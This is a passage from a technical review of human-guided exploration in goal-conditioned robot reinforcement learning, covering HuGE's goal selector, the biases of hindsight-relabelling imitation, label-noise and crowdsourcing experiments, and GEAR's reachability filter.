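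Together, the later methods address the missing failures, the dependence on fresh data, the cut-off at the end of an episode and the lack of a triangle inequality, though no single method removes all four problems in every setting. None of them involves a person, so they do not change what happens to a human choice. A better distance can identify goals at the edge of what an agent can reach, but many states lie on that edge. For example, turning a valve 90 degrees the wrong way may take as long as turning it 90 degrees the right way.

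## A goal selector trained on comparisons of states (2023)

In dynamical distance learning, a person steered the valve-turning hand by picking one state at a time, and each choice affected the hand only until the next one replaced it. Torne and colleagues wanted human feedback to have a longer effect, so their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses it to train a goal selector. A person judges which of two visited states is closer to the goal, and the selector learns from these comparisons to score every state the agent has visited, including the many that nobody has judged. The scores affect only where the agent explores. The policy learns by hindsight relabelling, and its training data doesn't include the human comparisons.

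A reward normally both defines the best behaviour and guides the agent towards it. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues did both, so a mistaken label could change what the agent was trying to achieve. On a goal-reaching task, the goal state already defines success, so people only have to provide the guidance. Torne explains in MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that the learned reward guides the agent towards places worth exploring without specifying how to complete the task.

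In HuGE, the agent learns a goal-conditioned policy from its own experience. During training, this policy has to bring the agent back to a promising state so that it can explore from there. HuGE doesn't estimate the number of steps between states.

### The training loop

Training repeats six steps:

1. The goal selector scores the visited states, and the agent draws one of them at random, with better odds for states that score as close to the goal. Torne and colleagues call the chosen state a breadcrumb.
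2. The agent returns to its usual starting point and follows its policy, with the breadcrumb as the goal.
3. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it takes random actions for a fixed number of steps.
4. The agent relabels the whole trajectory, so that each action becomes an example of how to reach the states that came after it.
5. The policy trains to imitate these examples.
6. Every so many episodes, a person compares a few pairs of recently visited states, and the selector trains on the collected answers.

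In the four rooms maze, the agent at first visits only states in the start room. A person who knows the floor plan prefers a position by the left doorway to one by the top wall, so the selector comes to favour the doorway. The agent walks there, and some of its random steps carry it into the next room. Relabelling turns those steps into examples of how to reach that room, and the next comparisons include states inside it. Once one attempt ends in the goal room, the agent has an example of the entire route and can start to imitate it.

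The rule for ending the walk in step 3 matters because an agent that lingers in one place fills its memory with actions that lead nowhere, and a policy that imitates them learns to linger too. When states are coordinates, the agent can detect lingering by comparing its last few positions. For images, Torne and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of images from the agent's own trajectories, labelling pairs a few steps apart as close and pairs many steps apart as far. The classifier is a crude form of the time distance from 2019, with only two values.

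### From comparisons to starting points

Let $d(s,g)$ be the selector's score for state $s$ and goal $g$, where a smaller value means that the state is closer. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that a person judges $s_1$ to be closer than $s_2$:

$$P(s_1\text{ closer}\mid g)=\frac{e^{-d(s_1,g)}}{e^{-d(s_1,g)}+e^{-d(s_2,g)}}$$

If $y$ is 1 when the person picks $s_1$ and 0 when they pick $s_2$, training minimises the sum over all the answers of

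$$-\,y\log P-(1-y)\log(1-P).$$

To choose a breadcrumb from the set $\mathcal{D}$ of visited states, the agent draws each state with probability

$$p(s\mid g)=\frac{e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{D}}e^{-\alpha d(s',g)}}.$$

Torne and colleagues use the same function in both formulas, but the printed loss makes the function larger for closer states, while the sampling rule favours smaller values. Anyone who implements the method from the paper has to reverse one of the signs.

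The constant $\alpha$ sets how far the agent trusts the selector. For three states at distances 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are:

| α | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

With α at 0, the labels have no effect. With α at 5, the agent almost always returns to the state that looks best.

The number of states at each distance also affects which state is chosen. Suppose the agent has visited one state at distance 1 and a thousand at distance 3. With α at 1, it chooses the near state less than 1% of the time, because the thousand distant ones together outweigh it. With α at 5, it chooses the near state 96% of the time. Early in training, nearly all the visited states lie around the start, so with a small α the agent would keep returning there.

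The scale of the selector's distances also depends on the answers. If the answers never contradict one another, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between distances. Doubling every distance has the same effect as doubling α, so consistent answers concentrate the choice of breadcrumb on fewer states, while contradictory answers make it more even. This helps protect against random mistakes, but not against a mistake that everyone makes, because those answers are also consistent.

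### Three ways to explore a building

Torne and colleagues illustrate the case for directed exploration with a floor of nine rooms. The agent starts in the middle room and has to reach the top centre room by the only path there. An agent that relied on hindsight relabelling alone walked into the wall between the two rooms. A novelty-seeking agent used the same loop of returning and exploring, but always returned to the least visited areas. It found the goal after going down both sides of the building and visiting every room. With the goal selector, the agent followed the correct side and arrived much sooner.

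This is an illustration without measurements. Torne and colleagues measured the novelty-seeking agent only in the four rooms maze, where it ended 0.13 units from the goal on average, compared with 1.15 for hindsight alone and 0.02 for HuGE. About 90% of the improvement therefore came from returning to the edge of the explored area and acting randomly there, which needs no labels. But this maze is among the environments where direction should matter least, because every room lies on the route to the goal and an undirected agent has no wrong room to explore.

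Later work also casts doubt on the claim that an agent without guidance must explore poorly. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) gave agents one image or state of the finished task and had them attempt that goal in every episode. The tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg and navigating a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each of the three robot tasks, or in 400,000 episodes of the maze. The trained agents first succeeded after 3,197 to 15,895 episodes, depending on the task. Before then, they learned to move the hand, then push the object, then pick it up.

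Each agent used contrastive learning to estimate how likely it was to reach the goal after an action, and its policy chose actions with high estimates. The policy trained on many goals stored in memory but collected new experience only while pursuing the final goal. Collecting experience this way worked better on all four tasks than sampling goals uniformly from a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard ones.

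Liu and colleagues say they have no clear theoretical explanation for this. They did not compare their method with HuGE, and their hand-designed goals stayed fixed as the agent progressed, whereas HuGE's subgoals move forward with it. Still, the method that failed in the nine rooms, the imitation method of Ghosh and colleagues, is only one way of learning from hindsight, and others may explore well without subgoals from people.

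### Six simulated tasks with scripted labels

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on two navigation tasks and four manipulation tasks. The navigation tasks were the four rooms and a larger maze with attempts of 250 steps. In the pusher task, a robot arm had to push a puck around two walls. In the kitchen, an arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. In the last two tasks, an arm with a suction gripper had to stack three blocks in order (stacking) and build a small castle from four pieces (Bandu).

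In all of these comparisons, a program supplied the labels by evaluating both states with a hand-written score. For the kitchen, stacking and Bandu, the score adds a penalty for each unfinished stage, so it contains the correct order of the stages. For the mazes, it follows the corridors. The program therefore had most of the knowledge that a person would have to bring to the task. (Torne and colleagues also collected labels from 109 volunteers for the kitchen and trained a real robot with help from human labels.)

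The table gives the average final distance to the goal over four runs, as measured by the program's score. Each row has its own units.

| Task | HuGE | Oracle | Hindsight only | Reward model | Dynamical distance | PPO, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 0.4 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
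| Kitchen | 0.67 | 1.06 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 11.28 | 2.84 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 1.00 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.63 | 12.75 |

The oracle is HuGE with the program's exact score in place of the learned selector. The reward model is the method of Christiano and colleagues. PPO with a dense reward maximises the program's score directly. PPO with a sparse reward failed on all six tasks.

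Only HuGE and the oracle ended close to the goal everywhere. The comparison with the hindsight-only agent is the most informative, because both agents used the same policy network and learned by imitation, but explored differently. The other comparisons involve more differences. The reward-model agent, for instance, had a smaller policy network and lacked the sine and cosine features that HuGE's policy received, which help a network represent abrupt changes, such as those between the two sides of a wall. These features cannot explain all of HuGE's advantage, because the hindsight-only agent had them and still failed.

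In the large maze, PPO with a dense reward did better than HuGE. An agent can follow a score that falls steadily along the correct route, so there is little reason to turn that score into comparisons and learn it back. HuGE did better on the pusher task, where the score adds the distance from the arm to the puck and from the puck to the target but ignores the walls. PPO ended at 0.27 with this score, and the reward-model agent ended at 0.26 with labels based on it. HuGE ended at 0.11, although its labels had the same flaw. An agent that optimises a misleading score can settle where the score is locally best, while HuGE keeps trying other breadcrumbs and exploring from them. This is good evidence for separating exploration from policy learning, although it comes from one task and a program's mistakes rather than a person's.

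HuGE also did better than its own oracle on the kitchen, stacking and Bandu tasks, even though Torne and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound. These differences may be due to chance, as there were only four runs. In Bandu, HuGE's average of 0.36 has a standard deviation of 0.73. If the differences are real, a plausible reason is that the oracle always returns to the best state found so far, which may be a dead end, such as a tower with a badly placed block. A selector that spreads its choices over several states gives the agent other ways to continue. If this explanation is right, an exact distance is not necessarily the best guide to where to explore.

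### Comparisons from demonstrations

The selector can also learn from recorded demonstrations without anyone comparing states. If a demonstration moves steadily towards the goal, each state in it is closer than all the earlier ones. A recording of $n$ states therefore yields

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 1,225 for 50 states. (Torne and colleagues give $n(n+1)/2$, which is the count for $n$ steps, or $n+1$ states.) This overstates the amount of information, because the 49 comparisons between neighbouring states imply all the rest. The order can also be wrong if the person demonstrating the task hesitates or goes back.

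Torne and colleagues used five demonstrations to train both the policy and the selector before the agent started exploring. Imitation alone left the agent 1.91 units from the goal in stacking and 4.21 in Bandu. Continuing with HuGE reduced these distances to 0.01 and 1.87, but HuGE without any demonstrations reached 0.0 and 0.36. The demonstrations made learning faster, but on most tasks they did not improve the final result. The experiment does not separate the demonstrations' effect on the selector from their effect on the policy, so we cannot tell how much the comparisons derived from them helped.

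### Whether the policy stays unbiased

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong or missing labels slow exploration down but leave the policy "convergent to the optimal solution". They support this with experiments rather than a proof. In the four rooms, for example, agents with noisy labels took longer but still reached the goal. The general claim depends on the agent eventually exploring everywhere it needs to, and on imitation of relabelled trajectories leading to the best policy.

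The sampling rule weakly satisfies the exploration assumption, because every visited state keeps some chance of being the next breadcrumb. That chance can be very small. Suppose wrong labels have given the most useful state a distance of 3 and a useless one a distance of 1, as in the earlier example. With α at 5, the agent picks the useful state about once in 22,000 draws, which is too rare to be practical. Random actions must also be able to lead somewhere new, and the policy must be able to get back to the breadcrumb. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) points out that HuGE does not check whether the policy can get back.

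The assumption about imitation had come under criticism a year before HuGE. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what a policy learns when it imitates relabelled trajectories perfectly. Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing at the time, and let $Q(s,a,g)$ measure how likely $g$ was to follow. The new policy is

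$$\pi(a\mid s,g)\propto Q(s,a,g)\,\beta(a\mid s).$$

The factor $Q$ improves the policy by favouring actions that led to the goal, but $\beta$ can make it worse by mixing in habits the agent acquired while pursuing other goals.

This gives the labels an indirect route into the policy. Imagine a junction where turning left leads to the goal. Turning right leads away from it, but attempts that turn right still wander to the goal one fifth as often. If the agent has turned each way equally often, the imitating policy turns left with probability

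$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.83.$$

Now suppose that bad labels have put most of the breadcrumbs on the right, so that the agent has turned right nine times out of ten. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9\times0.2}\approx0.36.$$

The maze is the same and the policy has not been trained on any labels, but it now usually turns the wrong way. In this example, the labels bias the policy by influencing which goals are chosen.

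Eysenbach and colleagues found the same effect in a small navigation task with two goals, where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other. It learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one. They computed each update exactly, so a larger network or more data would not have helped. They also proved that the new policy can be worse than the one that collected the data, and that repeated rounds can make it even worse.

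Their remedy is to train an extra policy $\pi_N(a\mid s)$ that ignores the goal. Dividing by it cancels the average habit, and the agent then multiplies the result by its previous policy for the goal in question:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s,g)\propto\frac{\pi(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_N(a\mid s)}\,\beta(a\mid s,g)$$

On the benchmark tasks that Ghosh and colleagues used, this gave a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made the agent's actions uneven, and 62% when they made its goals uneven. They suspect that the standard benchmarks are accidentally easy because their data are nearly uniform. HuGE's four rooms and pusher tasks are modified versions of those benchmarks, but a goal selector is meant to make the choice of goals uneven, so HuGE may be closer to the harder variants.

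HuGE benefits from an exception. If the agent collects all its new data while pursuing a single goal, there are no other goals to average over. Eysenbach and colleagues show that exact updates then lead to the optimal policy for that goal. In the junction example, if the chances of reaching the goal stay the same, the probability of turning left rises from 0.36 to 0.74 after one such round and to 0.93 after the next. A good selector comes close to this situation once the agent has reached the goal, because most breadcrumbs then lie at or near it. A selector trained on bad labels may keep sending the agent elsewhere. The argument that the policy converges is therefore strongest when the labels are good and weaker when they are bad, which is the case Torne and colleagues wanted it to cover.

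### Why imitation often works anyway

Randomness in the environment causes problems for imitation even when the agent pursues its goals equally often. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions and a single step. Each action reaches its own target with probability 0.6 and the other target otherwise. The best policy always takes the action that matches its goal, and succeeds 60% of the time.

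Suppose the agent starts with this policy and pursues both goals equally often. Among the attempts that ended at a given target, 60% used the matching action and 40% got there by bad luck with the other one. The imitating policy copies both, so it chooses correctly only 60% of the time and succeeds with probability

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52.$$

A single round of learning has removed most of the advantage over guessing, and further rounds do not bring it back.

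Relabelling is much more reliable in deterministic environments, where actions have fixed effects. Ghosh and colleagues had proved that, if the data from such an environment include every action, the policy that best fits the relabelled data is also the best at reaching goals. But this guarantee weakens quickly when learning is imperfect. If the learned action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by up to 1%, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.5 in the chance of success over 50 steps.

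*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a defence of imitation. It proves that in a finite, deterministic environment, exact imitation is optimal from the first update onwards if the initial policy gives every action some chance. It also proves that for a given number of updates, small enough randomness in the environment causes only a small loss. For unlimited updates, the proof needs extra conditions or a version that always mixes in some random actions. These results don't cover errors from neural networks or limited data. Physics simulators are close to deterministic, which may explain why imitation did well on HuGE's tasks.

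These proofs rely on the policy receiving both a goal and the exact number of steps in which to reach it. HuGE leaves out the number of steps. If the agent can never reach the goal in ten steps by turning right at the junction, then no attempt in which it turned right is an example of reaching the goal in ten steps. $Q$ is zero for that action, and the policy won't copy it, however often the agent has turned right.

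HuGE's policy receives only the state and the goal, not the number of steps remaining, so it can learn to waste time. Suppose the agent stands still in a doorway for nine steps and then moves through it to the goal. All ten actions become examples of how to get from the doorway to the goal. A policy that also receives the number of steps remaining can learn to wait when ten remain and move when one remains. Without that number, it learns to stand still nine times out of ten. HuGE reduces this problem in practice by ending a walk when the agent gets stuck and by leaving redundant states out of the memory. But these rules only change the training data, and the 2025 proofs do not cover the resulting policy.

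A later method, *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, adds information about failure to imitation. The agent imitates each trajectory as a route to the states it reached, and also estimates how close the final state came to the original goal, using a similarity measure learned from which states tend to occur close together in time. If the final state was far from the goal, training lowers the estimated chance that the actions taken lead to that goal. At the junction, an attempt that aimed for the goal, turned right and missed it would count against turning right, whereas imitation alone would only teach the agent how to reach the wrong place.

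## How many labels the goal selector needs, and what wrong labels do (2023)

HuGE's policy never trains on the human comparisons, so missing or wrong labels should mostly just slow the agent down. Torne and colleagues tested this by changing one property of the labels at a time. They ran nearly all of these tests in the four rooms maze, where a program made the comparisons using the distance to the goal. Separate runs used labels from people, on three simulated tasks and a real robot.

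### How often to ask, and how much

In the first test, the program answered a round of questions every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. An episode in this maze lasts 50 steps, so a run of 500,000 steps has 10,000 rounds at the shortest interval and 20 at the longest. With more frequent labels, agents reached the goal in fewer steps but used more labels in total.

Long intervals between rounds of labelling slow training because the selector's scores go out of date. When the agent first enters a room, the selector has no comparisons from that room, so until the next round it can only extrapolate from earlier rooms. Torne and colleagues recommend asking for comparisons rarely in simulation, where episodes run quickly, and often on a real robot, where episodes usually take longer than labelling.

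The second test kept the interval fixed and varied the number of labels per round. Five labels worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one label was much worse, probably because questions in the same round overlap. The program compared states from the last ten steps of episodes, and many of these lie close together. A few comparisons are enough to establish that the doorway is better than the wall, and the rest repeat the same information. A single comparison may involve two positions beside the same wall, which gives little information about where to go.

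When people supplied the labels in the four rooms and pusher tasks, they answered 20 questions every 50 episodes. If the result for scripted labels also holds for people, they could have answered a quarter as many.

Torne and colleagues separately tested how quickly the selector learns when exploration is not a problem. They trained it on up to 100 comparisons of positions drawn from the whole maze, then tested it on new pairs. After a handful of comparisons, it could often pick the state nearer the goal, even when the two states were close together. A real run needs more labels because the agent discovers the maze gradually, and the selector needs new comparisons as the agent explores.

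### What training a selector saves

Dynamical distance learning used each human choice directly, by making the chosen state the goal until the next choice. Torne and colleagues compared this way of using choices with a trained selector, in four runs at each of three intervals:

| Episodes between rounds | Labels saved by the selector | Failed runs with direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | none reported |
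| 100 | 40% | 2 of 4 |
| 500 | 59% | 3 of 4 |

If the agent uses the human's choices directly as goals, it explores around one state until the next question. With 500 episodes between questions, that is 25,000 steps around a state that may have stopped being useful after the first few hundred. A goal selector can score states that the agent reached after the last question, so the subgoals keep advancing.

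Only one run with direct choices succeeded at the longest interval, so the 59% figure has little data behind it. The difference in failures is more informative because it means a person can leave the agent alone for longer. This is HuGE's main advantage over the 2019 method for someone who only wants to give occasional feedback.

### Wrong answers

To imitate careless judges, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances from which the program worked out its answers. They tried noise levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, in a maze where the start is about 1.6 units from the goal. How many answers this reverses depends on how far apart the states are. If the noise level is a standard deviation and each state gets its own error, the proportion of wrong answers is:

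| Noise level | States 0.1 apart | 0.5 apart (about one room) | 1.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 24% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 47% | 36% | 14% |

The agent reached the goal at every noise level, but took more steps to do so as noise increased. The table helps to explain why it still succeeded. Even at the highest noise level, answers about states one room apart are right 64% of the time, and a majority of 21 such answers would be right about nine times in ten. The selector pools answers about neighbouring positions in much the same way, so it can still learn the general direction from unreliable individual answers.

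Random noise of this kind can make at most half of the answers wrong, but people who judge by a different standard can get more than half wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets for a simulated hand manipulating a pen, which is more than noise alone would produce.

Torne and colleagues tested deliberately misleading labels that guided the agent to the third of the four rooms, just before the goal room. The agent still reached the goal, but the labels were misleading only about the last doorway. Labels that favoured the far corner of the start room would have been a harder test.

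### Vague and missing answers

Sometimes a person cannot choose between two states because they look equally good. Torne and colleagues simulated this with a program that answered only when the two distances differed by at least a set amount. With a threshold of 0.5, the selector could learn little more from the answers than which room was better. The agent still made progress, but clearly more slowly. Most pairs from the start room would differ by less than 0.5, so at first the agent would get almost no guidance on how to leave. Once it had found the next room by chance, the answers could guide it back there.

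In another test, labelling stopped for good once the agent entered a particular room, and the selector was not updated after that. The agent succeeded whichever room was chosen, but it took longer when labelling stopped earlier. Torne and colleagues attribute the success to random exploration, hindsight relabelling and the selector's predictions for places it had no labels for.

Those guesses can't all be right in this maze, because positions further left are closer to the goal in the start room, but the agent has to go right in the last part of the route. A selector that learned only to prefer positions further left would favour the wrong side of the third room. The agent can still get through because every visited state keeps some chance of becoming the next breadcrumb, and random actions sometimes carry the agent through the door.

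HuGE depends on random exploration, which none of these tests removes. When Torne and colleagues left out the random actions at the end of each walk, the method failed. The policy became less random as it trained, so the agent stopped finding new states for anyone to compare.

The small maze also limits what we can conclude from the tests. As the labels get worse, exploration becomes more like that of the novelty-seeking agent, which nearly solved this one-route maze without any labels. In a building where every room has two onward doors, there are 1,024 possible routes ten doors long, and poor guidance could send the agent down any of them. The tests show that bad labels need not stop HuGE when there are few places to get lost. They don't show how much the delay grows with the size of the task, and the figure of five labels per round may not apply to larger tasks either.

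### The same scores as a reward

At the highest noise level, the selector's scores had three separate peaks, only one of them at the goal. If the peaks are equally high and wide, HuGE sends about a third of its attempts to each. About two-thirds of its exploration is then wasted, but the rest leads to the goal, and relabelling teaches the policy how to get there.

An agent that used these scores as its reward could get stuck away from the goal, at a state that scores higher than those around it, because leaving would mean passing through states with lower scores. More practice would then make it better at reaching that state instead of the goal. Torne told MIT News that such an agent "would take the reward function too seriously".

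In the four rooms, HuGE learned to reach the goal with 660 comparisons from two people, but an agent that used the same number of labels to train a reward model failed. Some of the difference may be due to learning speed, because training lasted at most about 140,000 steps and PPO, which trained the reward-model agent, usually needs a lot of experience. But in a comparison with scripted labels that ran to 500,000 steps, the reward-model agent also ended 0.48 units short of the goal, about the width of one room.

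Other researchers have found that learned rewards are sensitive to wrong labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which 10% wrong labels significantly reduced performance, and gives about 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between people. In its own tests, raising the error rate from zero to 20% reduced some methods' performance by up to 73% on some datasets. The tasks were different from HuGE's, so these figures support the general concern about wrong labels but don't show how the methods rank.

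### From two annotators to 109

People supplied the labels in the following runs:

| Task | Annotators | Labels | Demonstrations at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 2 | 660 | 0 |
| Pusher | 4 | 2,780 | 0 |
| Kitchen, small group | 4 | 1,670 | 5 |
| Kitchen, large group | 109 | 2,678 | 5 |
| Robot moving objects | 1 | about 130 | 5 |
| Robot drawing | 1 | 150 | 5 |

(For the small kitchen group, Torne and colleagues also give a count of 1,600 labels, and one version of the work mentions six annotators instead of four.)

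In the four rooms and pusher runs, the annotators saw a simple drawing with the two states in blue and red and the goal in green. They clicked the colour of the nearer state, or a grey button if they couldn't decide. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the system skipped the round and training went on. Both agents learned their tasks from scratch, which is the clearest evidence that human comparisons can guide HuGE without demonstrations. However, the pusher run used 2,780 labels, which is a lot for pushing one puck around two walls.

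The larger kitchen experiment ran for 12 hours on a website that anyone with the link could use from a phone or computer. The site showed two images from the robot's attempts, with buttons for left, right and "I don't know". Torne and colleagues asked each person for 30 answers, which took about two minutes. They received 2,678 answers, about 25 per person, which took less than four hours of human time in total.

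The 109 participants were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators. They lived in 13 countries, but 72% lived in the United States or Spain. Among them, 73% were under 35 and a similar proportion had a university degree. They had no special training in robotics for the task, but the instructions listed the three things to open in the correct order, and a video showed the robot opening them successfully. The participants therefore only had to recognise how far along the sequence each image was, rather than work out the subgoals themselves.

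This kind of outside testing is fairly rare. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review that covered preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than their authors.

The agent trained on the large group's labels learned better than those trained on scripted labels or on labels from four people. Torne and colleagues suggest that people may notice things the program's simple score leaves out, though the experiment does not test this. The explanation is plausible because the score measures only the distance from the arm to the next handle, how far that door has opened and how many stages remain. A person could also see, for example, that the gripper is at a bad angle.

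The comparison between the two human groups is also hard to interpret, because the larger group gave about 1,000 more labels. It suggests that using many inexperienced annotators did no obvious harm, but it isn't evidence that their variety helped. *MENTOR* (2024), which tested a two-level method, found similar learning speeds with human and scripted labels in a four rooms task.

### Two tasks on a real robot

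The real robot was a LoCoBot, a small mobile robot with an arm, which took in colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the first task, it had to pick up socks and put them in the right places, choosing where to grasp and then where to drop. One person gave about 130 labels. Torne and colleagues report a training time of 20 hours in one part of the paper and 30 in another, so the person gave one label every 9 to 14 minutes on average. A mechanism pulled the socks back to their starting corners between attempts.

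In the second task, the robot had to draw the letter U on an erasable board in 12 small movements. One person gave 150 labels over about six hours. A stray line stays on the board for the rest of the attempt, so the robot took only a few random actions at a time to avoid ruining a drawing that was going well. The task had no hand-written reward function, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

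The robot learned both tasks. According to Torne and colleagues, one annotator labelled each task, although the MIT News article about the work says the 109 volunteers supplied the data for these robot tests. No experiment tested whether a large group of inexperienced people could train a real robot.

### What the five demonstrations contributed

Both robot runs and both human kitchen runs began with five demonstrations. The simulated tasks give some idea of how much the demonstrations helped. In the table below, "neither" is the agent that used only hindsight relabelling, and the last column is the share of the total improvement that came from imitating the demonstrations. All distances are averages over four runs, and the labels were scripted.

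| Task | Neither | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and HuGE | From demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Large maze | 29.6 | 2.25 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 78% |
| Kitchen | 11.72 | 11.38 | 0.87 | 3% |
| Stacking | 4.1 | 1.91 | 0.01 | 54% |
| Bandu | 12.87 | 4.21 | 1.87 | 79% |

These proportions are only a rough guide, because the last part of a task can be the hardest. The published average and spread after HuGE are also exactly the same for the large maze and the kitchen, so one of those entries may be a copying error. But the kitchen clearly differs from the other tasks, because imitating five demonstrations achieved almost nothing there. The policy's head start therefore cannot explain why the agent succeeded in the kitchen with human labels.

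The demonstrations may still have helped the kitchen selector. If each of the five contained 100 states, together they would yield 24,750 ordered pairs, nine times the number of labels from the large group. Most of those pairs are redundant, but they cover the whole task in the right order before anyone answers a question. All the kitchen experiments with people used demonstrations, so we can't tell how many human labels the agent would have needed without them.

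*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) also used feedback to guide exploration, but its labels suggested how to change an action, such as "more to the left". In a simulated navigation task, the agent needed 350 to 500 of these labels, while 50 to 100 labels from demonstrations were enough. A program supplied both kinds. Schiavi and colleagues suggest that demonstrations did well because simply heading towards the goal usually worked. Demonstrations had no such advantage on their billiards task, where the best action is less obvious.

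The real robot did better in later evaluations than in the earliest ones, which came before it had practised much, so it learned something beyond the demonstrations. Some of that improvement could have come from relabelled practice alone. To measure what the 130 or 150 comparisons added, Torne and colleagues would have needed another robot run with the same demonstrations and hours of practice but no human comparisons.

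## Adding a test of whether a subgoal can be reached (2023)

HuGE starts every attempt from the same place, so every state in its memory lies on some trajectory from that starting point, and the policy has at least one example of how to get there. On a real robot, a person or a machine has to restore the starting position before each attempt. Otherwise, each attempt begins where the last one ended, and the agent may never have travelled from there to its target state.

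Suppose a robot arm pushed a block close to its target last week, and today the block is stuck against a wall. The goal selector correctly ranks last week's position as the closest to the goal. The policy has no examples of moving a block away from that wall, so the arm pushes without freeing it. The selector will then probably choose the same subgoal again. More human comparisons would not help, because the existing ones are already correct.

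GEAR, which Balsells, Torne and colleagues present in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, therefore adds the condition that the current policy must be likely to reach the subgoal from the present state. The subgoal must still be close to the goal, according to people's comparisons.

### Filtering before choosing

GEAR keeps HuGE's goal selector and its way of training the policy, but changes how the agent picks subgoals:

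1. Every few steps, the agent draws a batch of visited states from memory as candidates.
2. A density model estimates how common each pairing of the present state with a candidate is in the training data. The agent discards candidates whose density is below a threshold.
3. The agent draws one of the remaining candidates at random, using the goal selector's scores as in HuGE.
4. The policy pursues this subgoal. If the filter has removed every candidate, the agent takes random actions instead.
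5. Once the agent reaches the goal, the starting position becomes its new goal. When it gets back there, the two swap again.

The last step replaces the resets. One goal-conditioned policy learns both directions, and every journey back is practice as well.

If the present state is $s$ and the batch of candidates is $\mathcal{D}$, the filter keeps

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{reach}}(s)=\{\,g'\in\mathcal{D}: p_\psi(s,g')\ge\epsilon\,\},$$

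where $p_\psi$ is the density model and $\epsilon$ the threshold. With the selector's distance $d$ to the current goal $g$, the chance of choosing a surviving candidate is

$$p(g_{\text{sub}}\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{-d(g_{\text{sub}},g)}}{\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{reach}}(s)}e^{-d(s',g)}}.$$

(The paper's appendix prints a sum over all visited states, which would leave out the filter. The formula in the main text is the one to implement.)

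Density can be used as a proxy for reachability here because the policy learns by imitating relabelled trajectories. The policy should be most reliable at getting from $s$ to $g'$ when many of those trajectories pass through $s$ and later through $g'$.

In the four rooms maze, suppose the agent is in the start room and has three candidates. The density model is a simple table of counts, with a threshold of 5:

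| Candidate | Selector's distance | Recorded journeys from here | Chance without filter | Chance with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left room | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Doorway to the bottom left room | 2 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Another spot in the start room | 3 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Without the filter, the agent would usually aim for the top left room, which it has reached from here only twice. The filter means it will probably go to the doorway instead. Once the agent is there, the top left room passes the test and becomes an available subgoal if the memory contains nine journeys to it from the doorway.

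The threshold therefore controls how hard a subgoal can be to reach. In this example, a threshold of 1 accepts every candidate and a threshold of 20 leaves only the spot in the start room. Balsells and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 in the four rooms, and 5 worked best. They also varied how often the agent picks a subgoal. Picking one every 5 or 10 steps worked about equally well. Picking one at every step left the agent too little time to get anywhere, and picking one every 20 steps led to more aimless wandering.

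### Four simulated tasks

The simulated experiments used scripted labels. The agents had to learn tasks in both directions, such as opening and closing the microwave.

| Task | Steps allowed per attempt | What the program's labels were based on |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 50 | Distance around the walls |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen and living room | 40 | Distance around the furniture |
| Arm pushing a puck | 75 | Distance from arm to puck plus distance from puck to target |
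| Arm opening and closing a microwave | 100 | Distance from arm to handle until the task is almost done, then arm position and door angle |

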